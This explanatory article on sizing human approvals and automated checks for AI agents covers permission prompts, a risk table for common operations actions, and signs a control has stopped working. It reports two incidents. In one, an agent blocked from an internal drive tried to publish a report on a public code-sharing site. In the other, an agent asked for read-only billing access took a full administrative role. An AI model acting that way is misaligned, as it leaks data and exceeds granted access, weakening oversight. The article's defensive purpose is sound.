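Offering narrower permissions can make people less tempted to give an agent unlimited access just to stop the prompts. In the usability test in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of the 16 participants said they normally used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away. The test compared the ordinary "Always Allow", which gives unlimited use of a tool, with a version limited to a boundary such as a single folder. Participants chose the limited version in 46.3% of cases and the unlimited one in 13.3%. Reusing the limited permissions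 let 41.9% of the agent's calls run without a new prompt. The test was small, but it suggests that many people who click "Always Allow" want fewer interruptions and don't need unlimited access.

### Which control each action merits

In a survey by the monitoring company Dynatrace, 45% of respondents said that difficulty deciding when an agent may act alone was an obstacle to using agents. The table sorts five common actions by how likely they are to cause harm and how easily a team can undo it. The likelihoods are judgements, because nobody has published rates of harm for these actions.

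| Action | Likelihood of harm | Can a team undo the harm? | Control it merits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading logs | Low | Nothing changes, but nobody can recall leaked data | No approval. Read-only access, with secrets removed and no way to send data out |
| Restarting a service | Low if other copies are healthy | Usually within minutes, though some requests fail | Automatic health check, a cap on restarts and a circuit breaker |
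| Changing a schema (a database's tables and columns) | Moderate | Easily if it adds a column, with difficulty if it removes one | Trial on a copy and peer review. Approval and a tested snapshot before anything that removes data |
| Deleting a volume | High enough to matter, given the loss | Only with a backup or a delay before deletion | No direct permission. The agent proposes it, a person approves it and the provider delays it |
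| Widening permissions | Moderate, and hard to notice | The permission, yes, but not what someone has already done with it | The agent can never grant its own request. A person approves one narrow, temporary extension |

The survey by Salerno and colleagues supports the first row, since 98.1% of respondents were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds. The limit on sending data matters too. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent could not upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The company's automated reviewer blocked it. A network limit would also have blocked it, with no need to assess the agent's intentions.

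Restarts need a check on what the service does, as well as a cap. Restarting one of ten web servers is routine, but restarting the only copy of a database interrupts everyone who uses it, so it should require approval unless the database is already down.

The name of an action, such as "schema change", is a poor guide to its risk. Adding an empty column rarely loses data, but removing a column deletes its contents, and changing a column's type can damage them. If a team requires approval for every schema change, its engineers will see many additions for each removal and may stop checking which one they are approving. Software can usually tell them apart by reading the migration script before it runs.

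Widening permissions does no immediate damage, so engineers may underrate the risk. When someone at Anthropic asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing data, the agent chose a role with full administrative control over the cloud account. The automated reviewer detected the mismatch. Without that check, the work would have appeared to succeed, and the excess access could have stayed in place for years. Here *L* is the worst damage that anyone could do with the permission, including an attacker who steals it.

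An action can move to a different row when circumstances change. If the provider delays deletion, for example, a team could reasonably let an agent delete volumes that nothing has used for months.

### Signs that a control should go

The clearest sign that a control isn't worth the effort is that it fails when a team tests it. If engineers approve all 20 dangerous requests planted in a test, they probably catch fewer than 14% of such requests. If a better approval screen and fewer prompts don't raise that rate, the team should use another control for the decision and stop describing the approval step as protection.

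Another sign is that people overturn most of the control's refusals. Trębacz and colleagues monitor how often users override the automated reviewer, how much delay it adds and which commands it flags most. If it keeps flagging a command that people always allow, the rule for that command probably needs to change. Approvals that arrive within two seconds, for strange requests as well as routine ones, suggest that nobody is reading the requests. If approvals usually arrive after the incident is over, the control has blocked the repair without preventing any harm.

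Growing use of workarounds is also a warning sign. If engineers keep asking for the unlimited standing approvals that AWS warns against, the existing standing approvals are probably too narrow or the risk tier is too strict. AWS advises teams to check periodically for signs of reviewer fatigue and adjust the tiers.

A count of blocked actions is weaker evidence of a control's value than a measure of its results. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that the automated reviewer refused an action in about 10% of recent sessions at the payroll company Gusto, and takes this as evidence that the reviewer is useful. The figure does not separate correct refusals from false blocks, so it could equally mean that the reviewer gets in the way. DORA looked at results and found that board approval was not associated with fewer failed changes.

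A long run without harm is weak evidence too. If 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, a team that approves 1,000 actions has about a 90% chance of seeing no harm, with or without the control. It would need roughly 30,000 harmless actions in a row to be fairly confident that the true rate was below 1 in 10,000. Few teams will have that many actions of one kind, so they have to rely on tests and on estimates of how bad the worst outcome could be.

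When the signs favor removing an approval step, a team can first replace it with a notification on one service, keep the automatic checks, and compare the results for a few months. Limits that add little burden need much less justification. A rule against deleting the only backup can be worth keeping even if it never blocks anything, because it takes nobody's time and doesn't interfere with legitimate work.
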